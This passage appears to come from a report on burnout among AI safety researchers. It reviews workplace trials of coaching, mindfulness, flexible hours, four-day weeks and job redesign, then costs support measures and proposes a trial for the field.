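Those numbers could easily be wrong. A 5% monthly risk means 46% of sprinters would leave within a year, which seems high. If the risk were 2%, sprinting would stay ahead of the steady pace for almost three and a half years. Burnout somewhat more than doubled the Stanford doctors' chance of leaving, which is much less than a fivefold difference. However, that study did not compare doctors by how hard they worked.

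The amount of extra output from sprinting matters just as much. If sprinting adds 5% instead of 20%, and the monthly risk of leaving is still 5%, the steady pace is ahead by the fourth month. Very long weeks added little to the munitions workers' output, so a large gain isn't certain. AI safety organisations could record what their teams finish during and after a sprint, including work they later have to redo, because counting only hours would make every sprint look productive.

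The model also treats a departure as a complete loss. If a capable replacement starts the next month, the field loses little, although the person who burned out may still suffer badly. The loss is greater when an experienced researcher leaves. To measure the loss, organisations would need to record how long each post stays empty and how long a replacement takes to become equally useful.

The risk of leaving will probably be the hardest number to measure. If it is 5% a month for sprinters and 1% for others, about 26% of sprinters and 6% of others will leave within six months, and a study could usually detect the difference with around 50 people in each group. If the sprinters' risk is only 2%, a study would need around 400 people in each group, which together would be most of the field's estimated workforce. People who choose to sprint may also be healthier or more committed than those who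 don't, so a simple comparison could make sprinting look safer than it is.

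## What workplace trials show about reducing burnout

Employers can respond to burnout with measures aimed at individuals, such as teaching staff to handle stress, or with changes to the job, such as cutting the workload. Randomised trials can show more clearly than surveys whether either approach works.

### Changing the person or changing the job

The best-known comparison comes from trials with doctors. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of controlled interventions to reduce burnout* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 20 comparisons, nearly all randomised, covering 1,550 doctors. Twelve tested programmes for individual doctors, such as mindfulness, communication training or exercise. The other eight tested changes to the job. Five of these rearranged shifts or reduced the workload, and three made broader changes, such as holding meetings to improve teamwork.

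Interventions that changed the job reduced emotional exhaustion by d = 0.45 on average, compared with 0.18 for interventions aimed at individual workers. Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation converts them to points on Maslach's 54-point exhaustion scale.

Changes to the job lowered exhaustion by about 4 points, and programs aimed at the individual lowered it by about 1.6, based on the standard deviation of 8.97 that Panagioti's team used. Doctors in the comparison groups averaged 17.9. A drop of 1.6 points would be hard to notice. A 4-point drop is like moving down one step on four of the scale's nine questions, for example from feeling drained once a week to a few times a month. That is worth having, but a doctor who scored 35 would still be at 31, well above the traditional cut-off of 27.

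The difference between the two approaches was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it doesn't come from studies that randomly assigned doctors to one approach or the other. The studies of job changes involved different hospitals and staff from the studies of mindfulness. The three broadest job changes also included some training for individuals, so their results don't isolate the effect of changing the job. Panagioti's team used the earliest measurement after each programme, which gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. No study selected doctors for being badly burned out, so the results are a better guide to preventing exhaustion than to treating it.

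A newer review, *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, 2026), examined 54 studies published since 2016. The 39 that tested programmes for individuals generally reported improvements, while only seven tested changes to the organisation, with mixed results. Jacob's team did not calculate an average effect for either approach, so these results don't establish that programmes for individuals work better. The team counted significant results and rated the quality of the evidence, and a handful of studies will get a low rating even if the changes they tested work well. Organisational changes are also much harder to test, because researchers may have to persuade dozens of hospitals to have their staffing assigned at random, whereas an app can be randomly assigned to half the nurses in one hospital.

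Researchers also disagree about what counts as changing the job. Another 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace*, covers 11 studies with 1,669 participants. It lists workshops, training and psychoeducation (teaching people about stress and how to cope with it) among the effective organisational measures. But a workshop on stress doesn't change the workload, even if the employer organises it. The evidence still leans towards changing the job, at least for doctors, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

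### Mindfulness and cognitive behavioural programmes

Mindfulness programmes train people to notice thoughts and feelings without immediately reacting to them. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them distressed. In Jacob's review, 34 of the 41 studies that measured effectiveness found a significant improvement in at least one main outcome. Most of these studies tested programmes for individuals.

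That success rate is less impressive than it looks. A study that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22% chance of finding at least one significant improvement even if the programme does nothing. Publication bias probably raises the success rate too. Jacob's team judged only 7 of the 40 randomised trials to have a low risk of bias. Participants usually knew whether they had received the programme and then rated their own stress, so those who had spent eight weeks meditating may have wanted to report that it helped.

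Most of the studies followed people for only one to six months, and the benefit can fade within months. In a Vietnamese trial, health workers who took an online CBT course were slightly less depressed than a comparison group after three months (d = 0.18), but not after seven.

*Randomized controlled trial of the "WISER" intervention to reduce healthcare worker burnout* tested a positive psychology programme with staff in intensive care units for newborns. Their exhaustion was 5.3 points lower on a 100-point scale than that of colleagues on a waiting list, but the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 10.4 points. Exhaustion was still below its original level six months later, but this result compares people only with their own earlier scores, and some might have improved without the programme.

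In a Dutch trial, Jacob and colleagues compared a teacher-led mindfulness course with a self-guided digital version and found no difference in distress after six months. They conclude that the digital version, which is cheaper, works as well. Both groups improved, but without an untreated group the trial can't show that either version caused the improvement. The result still gives employers who want to offer mindfulness a reason to try the digital version first.

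### Coaching for doctors

A professional coach helps someone set goals, plan how to reach them and review what happened, but unlike a therapist, does not diagnose or treat mental illness. *Effect of a Professional Coaching Intervention on the Well-being and Distress* (Dyrbye, Shanafelt and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 88 doctors at the Mayo Clinic. Half had six coaching sessions by phone over five months, and the other half waited. The sessions took three and a half hours in total and cost about $1,400 per doctor. The coached doctors still had to see as many patients as their colleagues.

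By the end of the trial, exhaustion on Maslach's scale had fallen by 5.2 points in the coached group and risen by 1.5 in the waiting group. The number of doctors with burnout fell by seven among the 41 coached doctors who completed the trial and rose by two among the 41 who waited. Coaching made no clear difference to depersonalisation, job satisfaction, engagement or the meaning doctors found in their work.

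The gap is larger than the average effect Panagioti found for changing the job, but that doesn't make coaching the better choice. The percentage changes Dyrbye's team reported imply that the coached group started with an exhaustion score of about 33, so it had far more room to improve than the typical doctor in Panagioti's analysis. The waiting group started at about 29. A group that starts higher partly by chance will tend to fall further, which may explain some of the gap.

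The doctors were also unusually keen, since Dyrbye's team invited 764 and enrolled the first 88 to volunteer. The result may not apply to the other 676. The team took its last measurement as the coaching ended, when the doctors were probably most enthusiastic about it. The waiting group received nothing, so the trial can't show whether coaching helped more than regular conversations with a sympathetic outsider would have.

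Later trials mostly had similar results. Kiser, Sterns and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being*, gave doctors three months of coaching from other doctors. Among the 138 participants, coaching reduced burnout and, unlike in Dyrbye's trial, increased engagement with work. *Effect of Physician Peer Coaching (PPC) on Burnout in Hospital-Based Physicians* reports a larger fall in exhaustion after six months among 23 coached doctors than among 22 waiting for coaching.

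*Impact of coaching on physician wellness*, a review of 14 studies, five of them randomised, reports that every study with numerical results found a benefit on at least one outcome. Early studies of ego depletion looked almost as consistent before large replications cast doubt on the effect. Coaching has a more plausible mechanism, since a coach can help someone drop a committee or ask for different shifts, but it still needs to be tested in a large trial that follows people for a year or more.

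### Why a survey of British workers found no benefit

Many employers offer wellbeing programmes to all their staff. Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024) used a survey of 46,336 people in 233 British organisations to compare workers who had taken part in such programmes with workers who had not. Those who had done mindfulness, resilience training or stress management, or had used wellbeing apps, were no better off on several measures of wellbeing. Volunteering for charity was the only activity that seemed to help.

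Fleming's survey and the trials may have produced different results partly because trials recruit people who want the programme. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, cites a trial of a mindfulness app in which only about 13% of workers at two organisations took part. If the app had lowered those workers' exhaustion by 1.6 points, the workforce average would have fallen by only 0.2. Low take-up can't explain why Fleming's participants were no better off, since they did take part. But some may have gone to a resilience workshop because their manager suggested it, and they may have got less out of it than people who answered a trial's advertisement.

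Programme quality probably differs too. Researchers who run a trial usually train the instructors and record attendance, while an employer may offer one lunchtime talk under the same name. A survey that records only whether people took part will not distinguish between the two.

The survey's greatest weakness is that it measured everyone only once. Suppose the people who sign up for stress management would score 24 for exhaustion without the course, while their colleagues score 20. If the course lowers participants' scores to 22, it has helped, but a survey would still show that they are more exhausted than their colleagues. Fleming considered this problem in detail and compared participants with non-participants who were similar in other ways, but a single survey can't reliably show how people felt before they joined.

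Self-selection can also make a programme look better than it is. Fleming describes a randomised trial by Jones and colleagues (2019), which found that the people who used a workplace wellness programme were already healthier. The trial found few benefits, as did a second large randomised trial by Song and Baicker (2019). Both tested general wellness programmes rather than burnout treatments, but their results support Fleming's doubts, and their design is much stronger than Fleming's.

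The trials and the survey can therefore both be roughly right. A good programme probably gives modest help for a few months to people who want it. An employer who invites the whole staff to a resilience workshop should expect very little change in average burnout.

### Letting clinics choose what to fix

The Healthy Work Place trial, which Linzer and colleagues published in 2015, is among the better tests of changing the job, and it involved 34 American primary care clinics. In half of them, staff saw data on their own stress and working conditions and then chose improvements, such as a smoother way of handling paperwork or better communication within the team. When the researchers surveyed clinicians again 12 to 18 months later, burnout had improved in 21.8% of clinicians at these clinics, compared with 7.1% at the others.

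This is a respectable result over a fairly long period, although more than three-quarters of clinicians in the improved clinics saw no reduction in burnout. Because each clinic chose its own changes, the trial is better evidence for the method of asking staff what is wrong and fixing it than for any particular fix. That may make the trial more useful to other employers, since a research group can copy the method even though it has no patients.

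The World Health Organization recommends combining help for individuals with changes to the organisation, and the combination ought to do better than either alone. A German trial of this approach, by Mulfinger and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference on its main outcome. Jacob's team call the trial one of the most rigorous of its kind but rate it at high risk of bias, so it is weak evidence for or against the approach.

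### Control over working time

The trial most relevant to AI safety researchers took place in the information technology division of a large American company. In *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?*, Moen, Kelly and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned whole teams to carry on as usual or join a programme called STAR. Employees in the STAR teams gained more control over when and where they worked. Managers learned to support people's lives outside work, and the company tried to judge staff by results instead of hours in the office. The programme did not reduce workloads or contracted hours.

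Midway through the study, the company announced a merger. STAR reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress over 12 months and increased job satisfaction among employees first surveyed before the announcement, but it had few effects among those first surveyed afterwards. *The Effect of Employee-Oriented Flexible Work on Mental Health*, a later review, reports a significant reduction in burnout across the whole sample of 867 people.

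One explanation for the split is that flexible hours do little for someone who fears losing their job. If so, a similar programme would help permanent staff at a stable AI safety organisation more than newcomers on short grants. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear about the merger early or late, and splitting the sample makes real effects easier to miss.

Moen's team found that STAR worked partly by giving people more control over their schedules, and this change was already visible after six months. In an earlier study of 659 office staff at Best Buy, an electronics retailer, employees no longer needed permission to change where or when they worked. That programme did not directly reduce exhaustion, though people who gained control over their schedules tended to feel better. STAR is the better guide because the Best Buy study was not randomised.

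The technology workers in the Berkeley study of AI tools also had plenty of control, and they used it to take on more work. In STAR, by contrast, managers and teammates changed their expectations along with the rules. The trial can't show which part mattered most, but a company that offers flexible hours and still praises people for answering messages at midnight has adopted only part of the programme.

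### The four-day week

In the usual form of the four-day week, people keep full pay, work 80% of their previous hours and aim to produce as much as before. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* calls this the 100–80–100 model. It differs from part-time work, which cuts pay, and from compressed hours, which fit a full week's hours into fewer days.

Fan and colleagues published the largest study of the four-day workweek in 2025. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Each company first spent about eight weeks cutting wasted time, such as unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions shortly before the four-day week began and again six months later. They reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better mental and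 physical health, and their wellbeing was still high after 12 months.

Fan's team also surveyed employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours and found no similar improvement. Gizmodo reports that the gains were largest among people whose working week shrank by eight hours or more, as one would expect if shorter hours were responsible. But the average reduction was only about five hours, according to HealthDay, so many people did not get the equivalent of a full day off.

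The companies volunteered rather than being randomly assigned, and a firm that wants a four-day week may already have considerate managers and work that is easy to rearrange. The comparison companies had shown interest in the scheme but had not joined, perhaps because they were too busy, which could itself have made their staff do worse. Employees also knew that favourable answers might help them keep their extra day off. Companies reorganised their work at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from having fewer meetings.

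Other evidence on shorter hours is more mixed. *An organizational working time reduction and its impact* describes an organisation that cut some employees' working week by six hours. After nine months, these employees' general wellbeing had not clearly changed and they felt somewhat worse about their work, although women whose hours fell had less conflict between work and family. The benefits may have been limited because people had to fit the same tasks into less time, but this study did not assign employees at random either.

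Researchers have tested shorter hours with random assignment, though not a four-day week specifically. *Effectiveness of Workplace Interventions for Improving Working Conditions* describes a Swedish trial of 919 social workers, technical staff, carers and call-centre workers in 2005 and 2006, in which 17 workplaces cut hours by 25% on full pay and 16 carried on as before. After 18 months, according to Schiller and colleagues (2017), employees on shorter hours slept 23 minutes longer on workdays and reported less stress than the others, although the effects were small. This is good reason to believe that a substantial cut in hours helps people recover, but the benefits may be smaller than enthusiasts for the four-day week suggest.

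### Sabbaticals

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of sabbaticals, the breaks of several months that universities and some companies give to long-serving staff. The best evidence is a 2010 study by Davidson et al., which compared 129 academics on sabbatical with 129 similar colleagues who kept working. Wellbeing rose during the sabbatical but did not change among those who kept working. Academics on sabbatical gained more if they detached from their usual work and had more control over how they spent the time.

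Universities choose who gets a sabbatical, often on the strength of a research plan, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. More importantly, feeling better while away doesn't show that the benefits last. They could fade as those of a holiday do, though more slowly, if the person returns to the same workload. A useful trial would randomly assign staff who are due a sabbatical to go this year or next, and measure burnout six months after the first group returns.

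### Retention and the quality of work

An employer also needs to know whether people stay and do good work. Most trials measure only how participants feel, though a few have measured more than that. Jacob's team recommends that future trials treat retention as a main outcome.

| Change | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Voluntary departures over almost three years | Fewer in STAR teams |
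| STAR | Employees' ratings of their own performance | Little change |
| Healthy Work Place | Medical errors and quality of care | No overall improvement |
| Two-week instead of four-week hospital rotations | Patients' unplanned return visits | About 21% with either length |
| Wellness programme (Song and Baicker) | Absence, length of employment and job performance | No clear difference after 18 months |
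| British four-day week pilot | Departures and sick days | Both fell, but there was no comparison group |

The strongest result on retention comes from STAR. Moen, Kelly and colleagues, in *Can a Flexibility/Support Initiative Reduce Turnover Intentions and Exits?*, found that employees in STAR teams were less likely to be thinking of leaving after 12 months and less likely to quit over almost three years. These were technical workers who, like many experienced AI safety researchers, had good job prospects elsewhere. Their work does not seem to have suffered. Bray, Hinde and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of a flexibility/support intervention on work performance*, found little effect on performance in either direction, although they relied on employees' ratings of their own work, which few people judge well.

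In the rotation trial (Lucas and colleagues, 2012), senior hospital doctors worked both two-week and four-week stretches on the wards, in random order. They were less burned out after the shorter stretches, and their patients were no more likely to return unexpectedly. However, junior doctors and students rated the seniors' teaching lower when the rotations were short. If an AI safety organisation moved supervisors between projects more often, the supervisors could likewise be less burned out but know their students less well.

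In the British pilot, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees tried a four-day week for six months in 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that staff took fewer sick and personal days. The organisers also reported 57% fewer departures than in the same months of 2021. Unusually many people were changing jobs that year, so departures might have fallen even without the shorter week. People planning to leave may also wait until a popular trial ends. More than 90% of the companies in Fan's larger study kept the four-day week, but this shows only that managers were satisfied, because Fan's team did not analyse company productivity.

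These results give little evidence that reducing burnout automatically improves the quality of work. The Healthy Work Place trial improved clinicians' wellbeing but did not reduce errors, and neither STAR nor the shorter rotations clearly improved performance. Still, relieving burnout without harming the work is good in itself. None of these studies measured anything like the quality of research.

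Studying retention also requires large trials. A trial needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly departures from 15% to 10%, and more if it assigns whole teams rather than individuals. Dyrbye's coaching trial had 44 people in each group and lasted five months, so even a large effect on departures would probably have gone undetected.

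## How organisations can keep and support alignment researchers

Alignment researchers can already turn to peer groups, directories of therapists, welfare staff at fellowships and employers' health benefits. Most of this support is cheap, but no randomised trial seems to have tested any of it on people in AI safety, so the case for each measure depends on evidence from other jobs and simple calculations.

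### The CBT Lab and its eight extra hours

The best-studied programme is the CBT Lab, run by Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money). Groups of five or six meet online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and once more in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Rethink Wellbeing asks participants for four to five hours a week, including the meeting. The winter 2026–27 groups are free, but participants pay a $200 deposit, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

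Staff say Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab can add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the higher figure, which comes from the 2024 groups. Participants worked 2.7 hours a week longer on average. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. Only the second part is a productivity gain in the usual sense. For someone who already can't switch off, working longer might even be a bad sign.

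The average also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because eight dropped out and three skipped the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4. Some of the others would probably have improved anyway, since people tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual.

*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026), a larger evaluation with the same problem, followed 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. Over 12 weeks, productivity rose by d = 0.37 to 0.52, and symptoms of depression fell by 2 to 2.5 points on a 24-point scale. The results were similar in all three years, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but people may sign up at a low point every year and improve anyway. Attendance was much lower in a version with less guidance (51%, against 81% in the usual format),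 yet the results did not reliably differ. The groups were small, but this is what one would expect if much of the improvement had little to do with the sessions.

Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that its figures don't show cause and effect, and the true gain is probably well below eight hours. The programme takes about 54 hours of a participant's time, but even a lasting gain of one hour a week would make up for that in about a year.

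### Directories, welfare staff and benefits

One-to-one help with finding care has become harder to get. The Mental Health Navigator began in 2019, after 30% of 303 people in a survey of the effective altruism community said they could benefit from such a service. Volunteers met people individually and pointed them towards suitable help. According to the charity's 2025 update, its one-to-one service closed permanently in early 2024. Most of the volunteers had taken new jobs, and the charity couldn't afford the £400–500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement, which would have been at most £5,000 for ten. A general list of low-cost resources survives, along with a separate directory of therapists and coaches for the community, which Julia Wise now manages.

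Some fellowships employ welfare staff. MATS has community managers in Berkeley and London who look after fellows' wellbeing, as well as about 30 research managers who help with the research itself. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, advertised for a Community Health Lead for early 2026 in *Join the Team*, its set of job adverts. The duties were regular check-ins, workshops on stress, a peer support system and handling crises. At the advertised pay of £40,320–45,320 a year, four months of full-time work would cost about £13,000–15,000. The same document lists "Intensity" among ERA's values, citing high stakes and limited time, so the Community Health Lead may have had to restrain the intensity that ERA was recruiting for.

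METR supports its staff with benefits including unlimited time off, 21 weeks of parental leave and a budget for management coaching. Its 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, also lists money for therapy and medication. Most staff took four to six weeks off a year, according to its 2024 advert, *Head of People*.

Money for new support projects may also be available. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has an open call titled *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covers "supporting people doing this work". The call doesn't mention mental health, but a peer support programme seems to qualify. It is not mainly for technical research, so most researchers couldn't use it to extend their own funding.

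### Longer contracts and clearer work

A longer grant spares a researcher a recurring threat to their income and the weeks they would spend reapplying. The evidence that this reduces burnout is indirect, such as STAR's weaker results among employees who already knew about the merger. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to longer contracts and measured burnout.

Longer grants cost a funder extra only when it would otherwise have stopped paying. If one in five grants of $100,000 a year would have ended after the first year, promising a second year costs an average of $20,000 per grant. Promising instead three months' pay to anyone refused a renewal costs an average of $5,000 per grant and gives them time to find other work. Coefficient Giving frequently provides multi-year support, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

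Intermediate goals could give alignment researchers some of the feedback they lack. For example, a researcher could aim to find out by the end of March whether a monitor catches half of the planted sabotage, and either answer would be progress. The broader goal of making an AI takeover less likely provides no feedback, however hard they work. Intermediate goals may keep researchers' sense of efficacy from falling, though the link between efficacy and burnout is still a conjecture.

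Goals can also lead a team to do the wrong work. A team that counts papers will write more papers, whether or not they make AI safer. Someone has to ask every few months whether the goals still relate to safety. If they don't, that may be a reason to end the project.

Clear priorities reduce the pull of other urgent work, and they cut the workload if the lowest-ranked projects stop. The evidence here is somewhat better, since asking staff what was wrong and fixing it reduced burnout in the Healthy Work Place trial. AI safety organisations seem to have room for improvement. Several newcomers at a 2026 residency in Berkeley were surprised by how often senior colleagues left expectations unclear or forgot tasks that weren't urgent, although some of them were excellent in an emergency. Coaching a manager would cost about $1,400 at the price in the Mayo Clinic trial, but that trial did not test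 whether coaching makes people better at managing others.

### Time off that people actually take

Protected time off means a minimum amount of leave, a named colleague who covers the work, and no work messages. There is fairly good evidence that time off helps people recover, but the benefit of a holiday fades, so evenings and weekends need protecting too.

A required minimum of four weeks off may be especially useful for people who feel guilty about resting, because nobody has to justify taking time off that everyone must take. In *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023), Boettcher, a clinical psychologist who treats people in high-impact careers, describes the belief that leaving any capacity unused is a moral error. People who act on this belief put all the energy they recover straight back into work, so they are always close to exhaustion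 and risk burning out and needing a much longer break.

### Help that stays confidential

Boettcher puts the average effect size of psychotherapy at about 0.8 compared with no treatment. This means a random person who had therapy would be doing better than a random person who hadn't about 71% of the time. The estimate is for therapy in general, not therapy for burned-out researchers, and publication bias has probably inflated it. Boettcher also says the method matters less than whether clients find their therapist empathetic and trustworthy. An alignment researcher may therefore need a therapist who takes AI seriously, but not one who is an expert on it.

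Researchers who do confidential work may not know whether their agreement with their employer allows them to discuss it with a therapist. The therapist's own duty of confidentiality does not release them from that agreement. Employers could state in writing that staff may discuss their work with a licensed therapist, and list the few details they must leave out. They could also find one or two therapists willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. The legal work would take a few hours. The benefit is uncertain, because nobody has measured how many researchers avoid therapy because of confidentiality.

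People also need to know that what they say won't reach whoever decides on their next contract. Howie Lempel, former chief executive of 80,000 Hours, says in its *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025) that in earlier jobs he was usually too anxious to work for the hour before weekly meetings with his boss. He expected to have to admit that he hadn't done enough. Someone in that state is unlikely to ask the same boss for help.

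Support from inside an organisation is hard to separate completely from decisions about people's careers. MATS has a separate wellbeing team, but the team is part of the same organisation that offers fellows an extension. ERA wanted its Community Health Lead to keep sensitive information confidential and to raise fellows' concerns with other staff, which is reasonable only if the fellow agrees. An outside therapist who bills the employer without naming clients avoids most of the problem at little extra cost. No trial seems to have tested whether separation makes people more willing to seek help, but it is unlikely to make them less willing.

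### Early check-ins

Regular check-ins are meant to catch exhaustion before a backlog builds up. A group could use Maslach's full questionnaire twice a year, together with a short depression scale. In each of the three years, the CBT Lab's participants began with an average score between 8.6 and 9.9 on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. Clinicians often treat a score of 10 as a sign of probable depression, so many of these people may have needed more than a lighter workload.

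An outside body should hold the questionnaire answers and give the employer only organisation-wide averages, because in a team of five it is easy to guess whose score has changed. The questionnaire won't help unless managers are ready to cut workloads when scores get worse, though the evidence that acting early prevents later burnout is indirect.

### What this would cost a group of 20

Staff time is the main expense. The table assumes that everyone earns $350,000, the middle of the $250,000–450,000 range that METR advertised for researchers, and works 1,900 hours a year. An hour of their time then costs about $184.

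| Measure | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing goals and priorities | One hour a month for each person | $44,000 |
| Coaching for managers | Four managers at $1,400 each | $5,600 |
| Therapy | Five people have 12 sessions at $200 | $12,000 |
| Standard questionnaires | 40 minutes a year for each person | $2,500 |
| One more week of leave | People do no more in their other weeks | $135,000 |

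The first four measures cost about $64,000 together, or just under 1% of the group's pay. The extra week of leave looks expensive because the table leaves out any benefit of rest to later work. If rested staff made up half the lost output, the week would cost half as much.

### How much output does the field lose?

A 2026 estimate suggests that AI safety loses 6–7% of its output to mental health problems, with an 80% interval of about 3–13%. The person who published it had asked an AI model, Claude Fable 5, for a rough calculation, skimmed the answer and guessed that the true loss was larger. The interval is the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, not a margin of error from a survey.

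Greenberg's survey gives an idea of what the estimate has to assume. In that survey, 52% of respondents said psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. If these people lose a fraction x of their output and everyone else loses nothing, then:

total loss = 0.52 × x

For a total loss of 6.5%, x has to be 12.5%, or five hours in a 40-hour week. The ends of the interval correspond to x values of about 6% and 25%. All three values are plausible, but nobody has measured x.

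The 52% figure is also doubtful because of how the survey recruited people. If the true share in AI safety is 26%, the same value of x gives a loss of 3.3%. The calculation also compares these people with hypothetical colleagues who have no difficulties, but every workforce includes some people who do. Support would recover only part of the loss. If it recovered a quarter of a 6.5% loss, output would rise by about 1.7%.

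In a field of 1,100 full-time workers, a 1% gain in output would equal 11 people's work for a year, worth almost $4 million at $350,000 each. The person who published the estimate thought the field should pay at least millions of dollars for such a gain, and perhaps tens of millions. The lower figure seems reasonable, but paying $10 million would make sense only if a year of one person's work were worth more than $900,000.

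### Keeping one researcher for another year

Departures are a separate cost. Suppose an experienced researcher leaves the group of 20. The post stays empty for four months, and the replacement then works at half the old pace for six months. Colleagues spend two months between them on interviews and training. The group loses 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 months of experienced work, or 3.75% of its output for the year. It also saves four months' pay. If a month's work is worth exactly what the group pays for it, keeping the researcher for the year is worth:

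(9 − 4) × $29,167 = about $146,000

If the work is worth twice the pay, the figure rises to $408,000. For some jobs, pay may be a very poor measure of value. In its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account. That money can still do good later, so the loss from a vacancy is the delay, not the $30 million.

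At $146,000 per departure, the first four measures in the table recover their cost if they prevent 0.44 departures a year. For a group of 20 that normally loses three people a year, that means cutting the departure rate from 15% to about 13%. The case is weaker for a group that pays $100,000. The measures would cost it about $31,000 and each departure only $42,000, so it would have to prevent 0.74 departures a year. Either group could also recover the cost through better work from the people who stay.

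If the researcher leaves a year later anyway, the group has mostly delayed the loss. The delay is still very valuable to anyone who thinks the coming year matters more than later ones, but much less so to anyone who expects human researchers to have long careers.

### Would support weaken motivation, or go unused?

Stress and motivation may both come from the belief that AI could end in catastrophe. People change careers and work hard because of that belief, and they also lose sleep over it. If a therapist convinced them that the stakes were low, they might feel better and stop doing the work. This is a good reason not to treat concern about AI as a symptom. Organisations can still offer longer contracts or clearer priorities, which don't require anyone to change their beliefs about AI.

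The limited evidence suggests that support doesn't usually weaken commitment. One in five participants in the 2024 CBT Lab groups felt more committed to effective altruism afterwards, and none felt less committed. Rethink Wellbeing reports that 30% of 2025 participants felt more committed to their work. People who lost interest may have dropped out before the final survey, so these results are only mildly reassuring. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* describes older surveys in which involvement in the movement tended to go with better mental health, although some people said it made theirs worse. It also notes that this may have changed as concern about existential risk has grown.

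Another objection is that help already exists and few people use it. The community's directory lists about 80 therapists and coaches. One coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years recalls about a dozen enquiries outside conferences, fewer than half of which led to coaching. If researchers don't want these services, paying for more of them would waste money.

But more people may need help than enquire about it. People who feel guilty about resting may also feel guilty about spending time and money on themselves. Others may not know that help exists, and Rethink Wellbeing's staff say they struggle to reach people who don't read the community's forums. About 150 people joined the CBT Lab and two related programmes in 2024, when these were free or cheap, and the Mental Health Navigator once had a waiting list. Before funding another directory, a funder could pay a few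 employers to offer free sessions during working hours and count how many people come. Changes to the job, such as longer contracts, have the advantage that researchers benefit without having to ask for help.

Some people are right to leave. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, the psychiatrist Randy Nesse says he used to urge patients to keep trying and not give in to depression. Later he began asking them whether the goal was working out, how much more effort they wanted to put into it, and whether something else would be better for them and their families. He also notes that people who achieve great things often fail repeatedly first, so these questions have no standard answer.

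An organisation that judges its support only by how many people stay will be tempted to discourage researchers from asking whether they should leave. Someone who has spent three years on work they are bad at, or no longer believe in, may do more good elsewhere and be happier too. Resting first and talking to someone with no stake in the outcome would help them decide. Reducing burnout should lead fewer people to leave from exhaustion, but it may help others see that they want to go.

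### A trial the field could run

One trial could test both changes to the job and help for individuals. It would recruit 46 teams of about eight people, from as many organisations as possible. Half the teams, chosen at random, would immediately start manager training, a monthly review of goals and priorities, and a rule about which work to drop when something new arrives. The other half would start a year later.

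Anyone in any team could also apply for a place in a CBT Lab group. A random half of the applicants would join at once, and the rest six months later. Groups would mix people from different organisations so nobody has to talk about their boss in front of a colleague.

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the trial needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3 on exhaustion, a simple trial needs about 174 people in each half. Three adjustments change that number:

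174 × 0.64 × 1.35 / 0.85 = about 177 people, or 23 teams of eight

Measuring everyone's exhaustion beforehand multiplies the required sample size by 0.64, if scores before and after correlate at 0.6. The factor of 1.35 allows for teammates resembling one another, assuming a correlation of 0.05. Dividing by 0.85 allows for 15% of people dropping out. The trial would have 368 participants in total, equal to a third of the field's estimated workforce, so large employers would have to take part. Fellowships could supply some of the teams.

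If 40% of participants applied for the CBT Lab, that half of the trial could detect an effect of about 0.4. Kuhlmeier's team reported productivity gains in this range, but some of that improvement probably didn't come from the programme. The trial could therefore miss a smaller benefit that was still worth the money. A second round of applicants would make that less likely.

The trial's main outcome should be exhaustion, measured after 12 months for the job changes and after six months for the CBT Lab, just before the waiting group starts. Participants should also answer Maslach's questions about cynicism and accomplishment, and say how committed they are to AI safety. Rethink Wellbeing registered its 2024 study with a standard questionnaire on work productivity, and using the same one would allow a direct comparison. But the trial should report hours worked separately, so that longer days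 don't count as a success. Outside researchers could rate samples of each team's work without knowing which half of the trial the team was in.

The trial is too small to detect anything but a very large effect on departures. It should still record who leaves over two years and where they go, because later trials could combine these figures with their own. Someone who moves to a better-suited safety job should not count as a loss to the field.

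A university should hold the data, do the analysis, and publish the plan in advance and the results whatever they are. Rethink Wellbeing could run the groups but shouldn't judge whether they worked. Employers and funders should see only the overall results. Paying each participant $200 for completing all the surveys would make exhausted people and those who leave more likely to stay in the data.

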